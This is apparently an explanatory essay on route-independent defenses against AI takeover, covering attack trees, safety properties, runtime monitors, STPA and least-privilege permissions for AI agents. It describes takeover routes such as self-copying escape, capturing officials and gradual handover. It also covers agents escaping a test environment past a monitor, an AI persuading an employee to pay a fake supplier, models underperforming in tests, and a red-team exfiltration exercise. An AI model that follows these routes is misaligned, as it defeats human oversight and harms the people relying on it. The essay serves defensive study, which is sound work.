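# Defenses against AI takeover that do not depend on predicting the attack

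## Attack trees and the branches missing from them

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the ways of reaching it, and each way into the steps it requires. Security engineers draw these trees to find a system's vulnerabilities and decide which countermeasures are worth their cost. Researchers have drawn similar diagrams for AI takeover, in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans can no longer take it back. Such a tree covers only the attacks its authors thought of, so it is probably incomplete against an attacker more capable than they are. Some defenses do not need a complete tree. Defenders can limit what an AI system can reach, keep systems apart, prove that certain events cannot happen, or watch for the outcome of an attack instead of its method.

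### Schneier's safe

The standard account of attack trees is *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), a magazine article for programmers whose main example is a safe. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, opening the safe. Below it are four ways to do so: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. The attacker can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner, and one way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop. Eavesdropping works only if the attacker listens in on a conversation and the owner says the combination during it. A node that needs all of its children, as this one does, is an AND node. Nodes that the analyst does not divide any further are leaves. A route is one complete set of steps that achieves the goal. Cutting the safe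 open is a route with one step, and eavesdropping is a route with two.

The analyst then gives each leaf a value and works upward. In the simplest version every leaf is either possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if at least one child is possible, and an AND node only if all of them are. With the values Schneier made up for his example, two attacks survive: cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Costs pass up the tree in much the same way. For a node whose children cost c₁, c₂, …, cₙ:

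- OR node: cost = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)
- AND node: cost = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

The minimum in the first line is the weakest-link rule. An attacker at an OR node can choose the easiest child, so strengthening any other child doesn't make the node harder to attack.

In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the employer raises this person's pay until a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker switches to the next cheapest method (presumably, Schneier says, hiring thugs to make threats). Raising the price of a bribe from $60,000 to $80,000 therefore added no security. Schneier finds the same pattern in PGP, an email encryption program whose users worried about the length of their encryption keys. He compares lengthening the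 key to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, since an attacker who can capture the passphrase doesn't need to break the encryption.

### What counts as takeover

The literature on AI catastrophe offers several possible roots for an attack tree, and they are easy to confuse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, build their model around it. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, uses a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to put human society at catastrophic risk. A system with only a major strategic advantage might kill hundreds of millions of people without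 taking control of the world.

Takeover, as defined above, has two parts: AI systems hold decisive power, and humans cannot get it back. Neither requires anyone to die. In Barrett and Baum's model, an artificial superintelligence (an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects) first gains its advantage and then either uses it to cause a catastrophe or does not. They assume for the sake of analysis that losing control is not in itself catastrophic, but do not advocate this position. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a future of permanent disempowerment in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but have lost both their influence over civilization's direction and any realistic means of restoring it. This is takeover without extinction if AI systems hold the lost power. Extinction without takeover is also possible, since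 someone could use an AI system to make a weapon that kills everyone without any AI system ever holding power.

The second part of the definition separates takeover from harm that people can still undo. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts losses of control by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. "Deviation" covers minor, easily contained events. "Bounded" loss of control covers very damaging events that are difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example. Of the twelve scenarios in the literature that Stix and colleagues found concrete enough to plot, eight were bounded and four were strict, and all four strict ones ended in extinction.

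Takeover does not fit neatly into either of the upper two categories, because it is as permanent as strict loss of control but can leave everyone alive. Stix and colleagues deliberately left human disempowerment out of their scope because of its uncertain nature. A bounded event, however terrible, is not a takeover, though it may be a stage on the way to one. Telling the two apart while events are unfolding could be very hard. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible, and Stix and colleagues note that control can be lost without any identifiable moment when it happens.

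### A takeover tree with three routes

Published trees of AI catastrophe branch widely. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four scenarios in which AIs gain a decisive advantage. More than one could occur, since a system that had gathered power gradually might still find a way to make itself far more powerful. Barrett and Baum's model is a fault tree, which uses the same AND and OR gates as an attack tree but starts from a failure instead of an attacker's goal. Six conditions near the top must all hold, including that someone builds an AI able to improve itself, that containment fails, and that human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail. Below them, the tree branches into many alternative ways those conditions could be met.

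A much smaller tree is enough to show the logic. Its root is takeover, an OR node with three children, and each child is an AND node with two steps.

- Escape: an AI system copies itself to computers that its developers do not control, AND it gains control of infrastructure that people cannot do without.
- Capture: an AI system gets powerful officials to act on its behalf, AND it disables the institutions that could overrule them.
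- Handover: governments and companies pass their important decisions to AI systems one after another, AND they lose the practical means of taking those decisions back.

The third route needs no attack in the ordinary sense. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar case in which each act of delegation is reasonable on its own, but together these acts weaken the institutions people could use to reverse course.

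Consider what a defender has to do. If no copy ever leaves the developers' computers, Escape fails, however poorly the operators of power grids and hospitals protect them. Blocking one child of an AND node blocks that route, and the defender is free to pick whichever child is easier. The root is less forgiving. With Escape and Capture both closed and Handover open, takeover is still possible, and the work on the first two has only changed which route leads there. Every child of an OR node needs its own block, so this tree calls for at least three blocks out of six steps. (If one step appeared in all three routes, a single block would do. A set of steps whose removal leaves no route to the goal is called a cut.)

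Each of the six steps is also a goal, with alternative ways to achieve it beneath it in the tree. For example, a copy of a program can leave a building in many ways, and "block the copying" means blocking all of them. A leaf only marks where the analyst stopped dividing goals into smaller ones.

### Incompleteness

Schneier acknowledges that the method's weak point is missed attacks. He calls his attack tree for a safe incomplete and invites readers to think of more attacks. To build a tree, he lists all the attacks he can think of, has someone else add more, and repeats the process, possibly for months. Even then, he writes, "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack".

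*Attack Trees*, a chapter of a textbook on threat modeling (Shostack, 2014), gives the example of someone pouring liquid nitrogen on a safe and hitting it with a hammer. A designer whose tree lacks that attack will probably build a safe that does not resist it. Drawing a tree prompts useful questions, such as how someone might open the safe without the combination, but these may not lead the designer to the nitrogen attack. Shostack also complains more generally that nobody knows how many nodes a branch should have, so nobody knows when the tree is finished.

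An unmodeled branch is a route that exists in the world but is missing from the tree. If the tree correctly marks the root as possible, missing branches do not change that finding, because one working route is enough to establish it. If the tree marks the root as impossible, the finding covers only the routes in the tree. Blocking all of them still leaves the attacker any open routes that the tree omits. A careful tree may be complete, and any missing routes may be few or beyond anyone's means, but analysts cannot tell this from the tree alone.

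An analyst who overlooks a required step at an AND node makes the attack look easier than it is, which is a safe mistake. Listing a step that the attacker can do without is dangerous, because a defender may block that step and consider the route closed. In the small takeover tree, an AI system that people already rely on for essential services might never need to copy itself anywhere. There would then be a second version of Escape that doesn't require copying, and the tree is missing that branch.

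One remedy is to add a node labeled "other". Barrett and Baum do this throughout their tree, with catch-all nodes for other kinds of self-improving AI and other kinds of failure. The tree is then formally complete, since every possibility falls under some node. Adding these nodes is an honest way to show that they expect to have missed something, but engineers can't build a defense for a node that doesn't specify what to block.

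Another remedy is to draw on catalogues of known attacks. *MATRA* (2026) describes such a method for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. The analyst starts from a harmful impact, divides it into objectives, selects techniques from published threat lists, and maps them onto the particular system. This helps analysts avoid overlooking known attacks, but very little is known about takeover. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. It adds that coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, and that loss of control is harder to cover because there are no historical cases to work from. Existing catalogues may also be a poor fit for AI takeover. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, observes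 that a widely used catalogue of intrusion techniques is based on attacks that humans started, and warns that analysts may see only what they expect when a threat is new.

### An attacker that chooses the route

Engineers have long worked with incomplete fault trees. Jackson and colleagues trace the large-scale use of these trees to a study of nuclear reactor safety published in 1975, and note that the method suits fields whose failure modes people can specify and bound in advance. Omissions do less harm in such fields for that reason, and also because leaving a pump out of the tree does not make it fail more often.

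When a defense blocks one route, an attacker looks for another. Schneier could see the attacker move from a $20,000 bribe to a $60,000 threat because both were in his tree. If the next cheapest attack had been missing from the tree, the attacker would still have moved to it, and the calculation would have overstated the owner's security.

Missing branches matter more when the attacker searches better than the defender. When their abilities are similar, a fresh reviewer is a fair stand-in for an attacker, and months of review may find most of what an attacker would find. Schneier also lets the analyst ignore parts of the tree based on who the attacker is. Bored graduate students, for example, do not usually resort to bribery or blackmail. Both aids are weaker against a superintelligence, because human reviewers search among human ideas and the analyst can safely rule out little as beyond the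 attacker's skill. Barrett and Baum, following Bostrom, note that a superintelligence might escape containment through channels to the outside world that its designers had failed to anticipate. A superintelligence still cannot use a route that does not exist, but it has an advantage in finding existing routes that nobody included in the tree.

### Defenses that do not rest on the list

In the proposal examined here, the defender looks for a property P that every successful route to takeover must violate, and then secures that property, rather than listing routes and blocking each one. If takeover always requires P to become false, and P stays true whatever the AI system does, then no route succeeds, including those nobody has thought of. A defense is route-independent if the argument that it works has this form and does not rely on a list of routes.

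The owner of a safe can protect jewels from attacks nobody has predicted by keeping them somewhere else. A thief can pick the lock, bribe the owner or use liquid nitrogen, but none of these helps if the jewels are not in the safe, even if the owner has never heard of the nitrogen attack. However, the jewels still have to be kept somewhere, so this defense moves part of the problem to another place. It also makes the jewels harder to use, since an owner who keeps them in a distant vault cannot wear them at short notice.

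The argument has two premises, and either can be false. The first is that every route to takeover violates the property. Checking the routes drawn in the tree can't establish this, because the tree may be missing some, so the defender has to argue from what takeover is or from how the world works. The second is that the property holds against everything the system might do. A superhuman attacker that finds no way around the property may look for a way to break it.

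Four families of defense try to meet these conditions. The first withholds affordances (the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world) and permissions (the authorizations to use them), so that any attack route lacks something it needs. The second separates systems from one another, so that an attacker who controls one does not thereby control the rest. The third uses mathematical proofs to show that no permitted action can cause a specified bad event, often using an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that no permitted step can make false. The fourth watches for the outcome itself, such as power moving from people to AI systems by whatever means, and tries to keep that movement reversible long enough for people to act.

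## When one condition lies on every route

A defender who wants a property to hold whatever an AI system does needs an argument that covers attacks nobody has described. Computer scientists have built such arguments since the 1970s, because ordinary programs posed a similar problem. When several programs run at once and share data, their steps can interleave in far too many orders to test. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, showed how to prove, without checking each order, that none of them leads to a given error.

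### Safety properties

Lamport distinguished two kinds of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as a program stopping with a wrong answer. A liveness property states that something must happen, such as the program eventually stopping.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of executions that have it. Let σ be an execution, σᵢ its first i states, and σᵢβ those states followed by a continuation β. Then P is a safety property if and only if every execution σ meets this condition:

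- if σ ∉ P, then there is some i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

An execution that breaks a safety property therefore does so at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair it, so a finite record of behavior is enough to prove the violation. A liveness property cannot be refuted this way, because any finite record has some continuation that satisfies the property. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

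"No copy of the model ever leaves this building" is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite time and bringing the copy back does not undo it. "If people lose control, they eventually regain it" is a liveness property. Ten years without recovery would not refute it, because people could still regain control later. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property. For example, "people never go more than thirty days without control" is false once a loss of control has lasted longer than thirty days.

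### Invariants

Lamport's main example is a buffer, a temporary store with room for b messages. A producer program puts messages in and a consumer program takes them out. If n is the number of messages in the buffer, Lamport has to show that 0 ≤ n ≤ b at all times. He does this with an invariant. (In a later note on the paper, Lamport credits the idea of invariance to Ed Ashcroft, who published it in 1975.) Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, a paper on what proofs can establish about AI security, give a test in three parts for an invariant that is meant to rule out a bad event:

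1. It holds in every starting state.
2. No step makes it false.
3. The bad event cannot happen while it holds.

Each part concerns a single state or a single step. If the invariant holds at the start and no step can break it, it holds after one step, after two steps, and so on, whatever order the steps come in. This is mathematical induction, so there is no need to check each possible order separately.

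Finding a property that passes all three parts can take some work. The bound 0 ≤ n ≤ b fails the second part because a full buffer satisfies it and one more message would break it. Lamport therefore adds facts about how far each program has got. The producer reaches the instruction that adds a message only after checking that there is room. He then has to show that the consumer cannot use up that room between the check and the instruction, which is easy because the consumer only removes messages. It would not be easy with two producers, because both could check correctly, find the same last free place, and fill it. A constraint that holds for one AI system acting alone can fail in the same way when a second system acts between the first system's check and its action.

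Kang and Kim contrast this kind of proof with testing, where one successful attack proves that a system is unsafe but no number of failed attacks proves that it is safe. They show, under mild assumptions, that any procedure that tries a computable number of attacks on each program and declares the program safe if they all fail will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs, however well it chooses its attacks. Their theorem concerns procedures applied to all programs, so it does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. But a company cannot turn a long run of failed test attacks into a guarantee by hiring more ingenious testers, though such testers are useful for finding faults.

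"No step" in the second part has a precise meaning for a program, because the code determines what the steps are, but somebody has to decide what counts as a step for an AI system connected to people and machines. Kang and Kim point out that a proof covers a model of the system, and that it protects the real system only if the model includes everything the real system can do. The defender therefore needs a correct account of what can happen in one step, though no longer a list of attacks.

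### What a monitor can enforce

Many defenses monitor a system while it runs and stop it when it is about to break a rule, instead of proving anything in advance. Firewalls work this way, as do the parts of an operating system that decide which programs may open which files. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Fred Schneider (2000), who also co-wrote *Defining Liveness*, proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

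The proof relies on three limits on a monitor. It observes only one execution, so it cannot enforce a rule that depends on what would have happened in other executions. It cannot observe the future, so it has to stop any execution that is unacceptable so far, even one that would have become acceptable later. It also has to act after a finite time. Any rule that a monitor can enforce within these limits is a safety property. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until the seller delivers the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop.

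Not every safety property is enforceable either. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for this resource" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. A monitor can enforce a property only if it can stop the events that would violate it. Monitors that can also insert or suppress steps can enforce somewhat more.

When a monitor cannot enforce the rule that people want, it can enforce a stricter one. If every execution that obeys rule Q also obeys rule P, then enforcing Q enforces P. But Q may also forbid executions that P allows. In the extreme case, Schneider notes, a rule that forbids everything satisfies any safety requirement but leaves a system that does nothing.

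Another of Schneider's examples still requires a list. To prevent leaks, a monitor halts any program that tries to send a message after reading a file. It needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". This works whatever the program's reason for sending and whatever steps led up to it. But the monitor's designer has to identify every way of sending a message, and there may be many, some of them deep in the system. The rule also fails if the program can tamper with the monitor. Schneider therefore assumes isolation, which means that the program can't alter the monitor, and complete mediation, which means that every effect on the outside world passes through the checking mechanism.

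A list of channels is more dependable than a list of attacks because it describes a system that people built and can inspect, and each entry covers every attack that uses that channel. But the list can still be wrong. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim observe that the agents got out by a path that bypassed the monitor.

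### Cuts, drawn and derived

A graph is the easiest way to see how a constraint relates to an attack tree. Each point is a situation, and each arrow is a step from one situation to the next. A route is a path of arrows from the present situation to the attacker's goal, and a cut is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no such path.

Schneier's rules for the attacker's costs have a mirror image for the defender. If blocking the children of a node costs d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, and no step appears in more than one place in the tree, then the cheapest way to block the node costs:

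- OR node: d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ
- AND node: min(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

Defenders look for steps that several routes share because they need to defend each one only once. Such steps are an exception to the first rule that favors the defender.

Suppose a company uses an AI system for bookkeeping and wants to be sure that the system cannot send the company's money to a bank account it chooses. The company's analysts draw three routes. The system could order a transfer in the payment program, change a supplier's bank details in the company's records, or email a false payment instruction to the finance department. All three require a login on the company's network. The company removes the system's login, a one-step cut that blocks every route they drew. The system now only answers questions on a separate screen.

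One day an employee asks the AI system which invoices are due. It gives a plausible explanation of why a new supplier needs paying at once, and the employee makes the payment from their own account. This route was not in the tree. The condition "The AI system needs a network account" was true of the three routes the analysts had drawn, but they had no reason to believe it was true of any others. Even if a computer uses a clever method to find a cut, the cut is only guaranteed to block the routes in the drawn tree.

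A stronger constraint would have to cover every payment, whoever starts it. For example, the bank could agree to pay only suppliers on a list that the company fixed before it installed the AI system. This one rule blocks the three drawn routes and the persuaded employee, because money that leaves the company can go only to someone on the list. This assumes that all the company's money leaves through this bank, that the bank follows the rule, and that nobody can be persuaded to change the list. Even then, a supplier on the list might pass the money on. The company also can't pay a new supplier, even when it has good reason to.

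Constraints that cover undrawn routes have to come from somewhere other than the drawing, and there are three likely sources.

- **A physical quantity.** If a data line carries at most one gigabyte a day, a one-terabyte file that nobody can compress takes about 1,000 days to pass through it, whatever method the sender uses. The limit does not apply to a second line.
- **An interface that every effect must cross.** The bank plays this part in the example. The strength of the constraint depends on complete mediation.
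- **The definition of the outcome.** Takeover means that humans can no longer take power back, so every route to it must at some point remove their ability to do so. No counterexample is possible, because anything that leaves people able to take power back is not a takeover. But the definition doesn't tell anyone how to protect that ability.

### What every takeover needs

A necessary condition is something every successful route requires, including routes nobody has thought of. If defenders could find one for takeover and prevent it, they would have a cut of the real graph. A condition near the top of a published tree may be necessary only for the kind of catastrophe that tree describes. For example, Barrett and Baum's model requires an AI able to improve itself, but the gradual handover of decisions described earlier does not. Four broader candidates are worth testing to see whether takeover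 requires them and whether anyone could prevent them.

Every route to AI takeover requires hardware for the AI systems to run on, because systems that are not running hold no power. Denying them hardware completely would mean switching off every AI system. Defenders could more plausibly deny an AI system any hardware beyond what its operators give it. This would stop the system from spreading to other computers, but it would not prevent a handover, in which AI systems gain power while running where their owners put them.

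Takeover also requires **a way to affect the world**, and very little is enough to meet this condition. Text on a screen counts if someone reads it and acts on it, as the bookkeeping example shows. An AI system that had no effect on anyone would be safe but useless. Developers can block particular effects by withholding permissions, such as those to run commands or spend money. They then need a separate argument that the effects they still allow, including those of advice on the people who take it, are not enough for takeover.

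**Survival of shutdown attempts.** If people could switch off the AI systems that hold power and run their affairs without them, they could take the power back. A takeover therefore requires that people cannot both shut the systems down and carry on. This condition is broader than surviving an attempt at shutdown, because people may never make one. They might depend on the systems so heavily that switching them off would be a disaster, or they might not notice that anything was wrong. Defenders can keep off-switches working and keep people and equipment that can do the work without AI. They have to do this for every system that matters, and it gets harder with each task that people give up doing themselves. If people could shut the systems down but an AI system has persuaded all of them not to want to, it is debatable whether they can still take power back, so this is a borderline case of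 takeover.

**Power over human labor, or a replacement for it.** Computers need electricity, repairs and eventually new chips, and people currently do much of the work of supplying them. A lasting takeover therefore seems to need either people who keep working for the AI systems or machines that can do the work instead. A short one might get by on existing equipment, if it left people unable to recover before the equipment wore out. Governments might be able to limit how far machines replace human labor, because large numbers of robots and automated factories are hard to hide. It would be much harder to stop AI systems from gaining power over workers, because an AI system can pay people, deceive them or work through an employer who trusts it, and many of those people would have no way of knowing whom they were working for.

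None of the four conditions gives defenders an easy way to block every route. The versions that takeover clearly needs are close to the conditions for having useful AI at all, and some route can do without each version that defenders could deny. A narrower claim, such as "this model cannot leave this data center", is much easier to defend than "no AI system can take over", and if true, it rules out many routes, though not all.

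### Constraints from hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for writing constraints before listing the ways they could be broken. It treats a system as a hierarchy of controllers, each of which sends commands to the process below it and receives feedback. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. They turn each hazard into a constraint that the system must not enter that state. After writing the constraints, they ask which commands could cause the hazard if a controller gave them wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. A security version, STPA-Sec, includes an adversary's deliberate acts among the causes.

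*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA to a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The paper identifies eight hazards. One is that safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. It derives three constraints from this hazard.

- The company must keep its safeguards matched to the model's actual capabilities and autonomy, or ahead of them, at all times.
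- If the model gets ahead of the safeguards, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.
- If losses have already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit everything it did in that period and repair the harm. The model must not run again until someone has validated the safeguards against the capabilities it has shown.

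None of these constraints refers to an attack, so they apply equally to familiar methods and to ones nobody has named. They also include provisions for their own failure, which a simple prohibition does not. However, they set requirements without providing the means to meet them. Someone has to find out what the model can do, and a model that performs below its ability in tests could make inadequate safeguards look sufficient. To learn how the constraints might fail, Carlucci and colleagues had a language model help generate about 250 scenarios, which they reduced to about 30 types. In one type, an overseer correctly decides to stop the agent, but the company's approval process takes too long. This part of the analysis again depends on a list, which they warn may be incomplete.

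The eight hazards are also a list, and Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly name different ones. Nothing guarantees that every loss passes through one of the eight, so the constraints have not been proven to block every route. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) developed prompts for using STPA to find causes of lost control. They call applying this approach to superintelligent systems an open question, for which there can be no evidence yet.

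### Why nobody can simply forbid takeover

One obstacle to having a monitor enforce a rule of "no takeover" is that a safety property needs a bad event that happens at an identifiable moment. Barrett and colleagues distinguish decisive loss of control, which is quick and open, from accumulative loss of control, in which threats and weaknesses build up gradually until some trigger. Carlucci and colleagues set fault trees aside partly because they assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. If governments hand over many decisions in steps that each seem reasonable, a monitor that has to halt the process at the fatal step cannot identify that step.

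The other obstacle is that takeover depends on whether humans can take power back, which depends on what would happen if they tried, and they may never try. Two worlds could have identical histories up to today, with AI systems running the power grid and nobody objecting, and recovery might be possible in only one of them. Schneider shows that no monitor can exactly enforce a rule with a similar feature, that information must not flow from one part of a program to another, because whether it flows depends partly on what would have happened in other executions.

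Forbidding more executions may be wasteful, but it never makes a system break a safety property. It can destroy reversibility, however, because the forbidden executions may include the ones in which people take power back. For example, a lock that keeps everyone from tampering with an AI system's controls also keeps out the people who want to switch it off. "Recovery is still possible" could serve as an ordinary invariant if someone could tell from the present state of the world whether it was true, but nobody has a test for that.

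Defenders therefore enforce substitute rules that are broken at a definite moment. A government might rule that no AI system may control the electricity supply of more than one region, or that every automated decision of a certain kind must wait a day so that a human can veto it. An inspector can check rules like these, but they also forbid useful things, such as a harmless national scheduling system that would prevent blackouts, or a fast response to an emergency.

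A stricter rule is a sound substitute only if every takeover would break it. The one-region rule fails this test if AI systems in different regions could act together, or if AI systems could hold decisive power without controlling any electricity supply. In either case, the country gives up the scheduling system, but some routes to takeover stay open.

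## Limiting what an AI system can reach and use

An AI system cannot delete a file it cannot reach, whatever its plan. Operators can therefore defend against attacks they haven't predicted by withholding things that attacks need. They can deny a system access to particular files, accounts and tools. They can also limit quantities, such as how much data leaves a building, how many different answers a system can give, or how much computing power goes into training it.

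### Permission lists and blocklists

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder on multi-user computers, sets out two rules for limiting access. Under least privilege, every user and program has only the privileges needed for the job. Under default denial, which the paper calls "fail-safe defaults", the computer refuses every request unless someone has given permission for it.

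One of their examples is an airline. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent supplies, and a boarding agent can also print a list of everyone on the flight. The airline might prevent reservation agents from printing that list so that the right managers review any police request for it. To write the reservation agent's permissions, the airline only needs to know what booking a seat involves, not what somebody might do with a passenger list.

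A blocklist works the other way round. The computer allows every action except those on a list of forbidden ones, so whoever writes the list has to think of the harmful actions first. Let H be all the actions that could contribute to harm, including those that nobody has recognized as harmful. Let B be the actions on a blocklist and A the actions on a permission list. The harmful actions that remain open are then:

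- with a blocklist: H \ B (everything in H that is missing from B)
- with a permission list: H ∩ A (everything in H that is also in A)

A defender can write a list of permitted actions from the system's known tasks, but a list of blocked actions has to be based on attacks, which are not known in advance. A permission list therefore stops a new attack method unless the method uses only actions that the tasks require, while a blocklist misses it until someone adds it. Some permitted actions can usually still cause harm. For example, a reservation agent that can cancel bookings can cancel the wrong ones. Permitted actions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination, so checking each one on its own is not enough.

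If a permission list omits something it should include, the computer refuses a legitimate request and the user complains. An omission from a blocklist lets the computer carry out a harmful action, and normal use may never reveal the mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer denying access by default for this reason, and because some of the things that need protecting in a large system will always get too little thought.

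Permissions that can create other permissions are harder to deal with. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that to find out whether a user named O'Hara can read a file, an inspector has to check O'Hara's present access, whether O'Hara can change the file's access rules, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. An AI agent that can edit its own configuration, or create accounts for other programs, has every permission it could obtain that way.

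### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues apply least privilege to AI systems and add a step before it. Besides affordances and permissions, they consider the deployment context, meaning the system's purpose and the environment where it runs.

When a hospital uses an AI system to schedule appointments, the context is the hospital and the scheduling work. The hospital's email service is an affordance. The hospital might give the system permission to send reminders to patients but not to read the doctors' mail.

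The deployer first decides whether the context is high-stakes, as in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and looks for ways one failure could spread to connected systems. For each affordance, the deployer asks whether the task needs it, considers every action it could enable, and restricts it as far as is practical. The deployer then cuts permissions to the minimum for the task and weighs the benefits of any further permission against the loss of human oversight. Stix and colleagues warn that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more affordances or permissions.

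Many safety policies instead depend on capability thresholds, under which a developer adds safeguards once tests show that a model can do something dangerous. Stix and colleagues leave out both capabilities and propensities (what a system tends to do), because researchers do not yet understand well enough how either contributes to a loss of control. They do not say which capabilities, or combinations of capabilities, would be enough to cause one. Even without an answer to that question, a deployer can find out which accounts a system can log into and close some of them.

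Only part of the framework works without predicting the attack. Reducing permissions to what the task needs requires no list of attacks, but considering every action that an affordance could enable requires a list that could be incomplete. The same is true of the threat modeling and simulated attacks that Stix and colleagues recommend for finding failures that spread.

Least privilege limits an AI system to its job, so it offers little protection when the job itself carries great power. If a country puts an AI system in charge of its electricity grid, the minimum permissions include the ability to cut off a city. In the Handover route described earlier, governments and companies deliberately give decisions to AI systems, and every system involved might have exactly the permissions its work requires. The decision about context gives the defender the best chance to block that route, because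 the defender can refuse to give some jobs to AI systems.

### Working back from wrong answers

A deployer with hundreds of permissions to review needs to know which ones to remove first. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes using the system's mistakes to decide. The deployer tests the system on questions that resemble its real work, collects the wrong answers the system gives too often to be chance, and lists the affordances and permissions the system would need to act on them. The deployer then removes those needed to act on a wrong answer but not on the correct one.

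In their hypothetical example, an intelligence agency uses an AI system to help classify documents. The system has 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, and only some lines carry a classification mark. An analyst with only a secret-level clearance asks for a summary. The correct response is to suggest marks for the unmarked lines, send the suggestions to a human reviewer, and leave those lines out of the summary. The three wrong responses are to mark all the unmarked lines top secret, to mark them all unclassified, or to leave them unmarked and use them in the summary.

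Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the wrong responses would plausibly need, including reading documents at every level and sending summaries to the analyst. They remove two, so the system may no longer write new marks into the notes or use unmarked lines in a summary. These restrictions block all three wrong responses, provided that something enforces them. The system can still give the correct response because it can propose marks without writing them into the notes.

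Removing permissions can block a wrong answer without blocking the correct one only if the wrong answer needs a permission that the correct one doesn't. A misleading summary of properly marked lines needs the same permissions as an honest one, so removing permissions cannot block the misleading summary without also blocking the honest one.

The method still starts from a list of bad actions, the wrong answers that the test writer thought to offer or that the system chose. But removing a permission prevents more than the mistake that prompted it. Once the system cannot put unmarked lines into a summary, it cannot leak them that way, whether through carelessness or as part of a plan nobody has imagined. The system may also keep permissions that allow bad actions the test never brings up. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that tests like these can have poor coverage, be unrealistic, and be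 recognizable to the system as tests.

A deployer that denies all access by default could reach the same result without using the wrong answers, by granting only the permissions that the correct response requires. It would then have granted neither of the two permissions. The method is more useful to an organization that has already granted too much access and has to decide what to revoke first.

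### Agents need access to be useful

A programming assistant that can't open files or run code can only give advice, and wanting a more useful one can quickly change how much access a developer allows. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its engineering account *How we contain Claude across products*. A year earlier, the company would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic says its developers are more productive for it.

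Permissions accumulate even if nobody is careless, because people can justify adding one by pointing to a task that needs it, but removing one risks breaking work that others depend on. An agent needs every permission that any of its tasks requires. A general-purpose assistant's tasks can span most of what a company does, in which case it would have access to nearly everything even under least privilege.

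Operators can slow an agent's accumulation of permissions by granting them for one task at a time and letting them expire. The agent then holds only the permissions for its current task. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Cowork, a product for general office work. The agent gets a restricted credential for each session, which can be revoked separately from the user's own. Expiring permissions help less if the agent keeps a memory, because information it collects during one task may be useful in another.

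Some operators let an agent attempt anything but ask a person to approve each risky step. Anthropic tried this with its programming agent, Claude Code, and found that users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. When Anthropic instead confined the agent to a workspace with network access denied by default, requests fell by 84%. A firm limit on what an agent can reach can therefore reduce interruptions as well as restrict the agent, because people no longer have to judge every action inside the limit.

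Limits on access can also hold when the system's judgment fails. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions that looked like routine work. Claude sent out confidential data in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment could have stopped this, since the instructions came from a legitimate user and looked normal. An agent that cannot read the data or send it anywhere cannot leak it, whether the attempt starts with a deceived employee, an outside attacker or the model itself.

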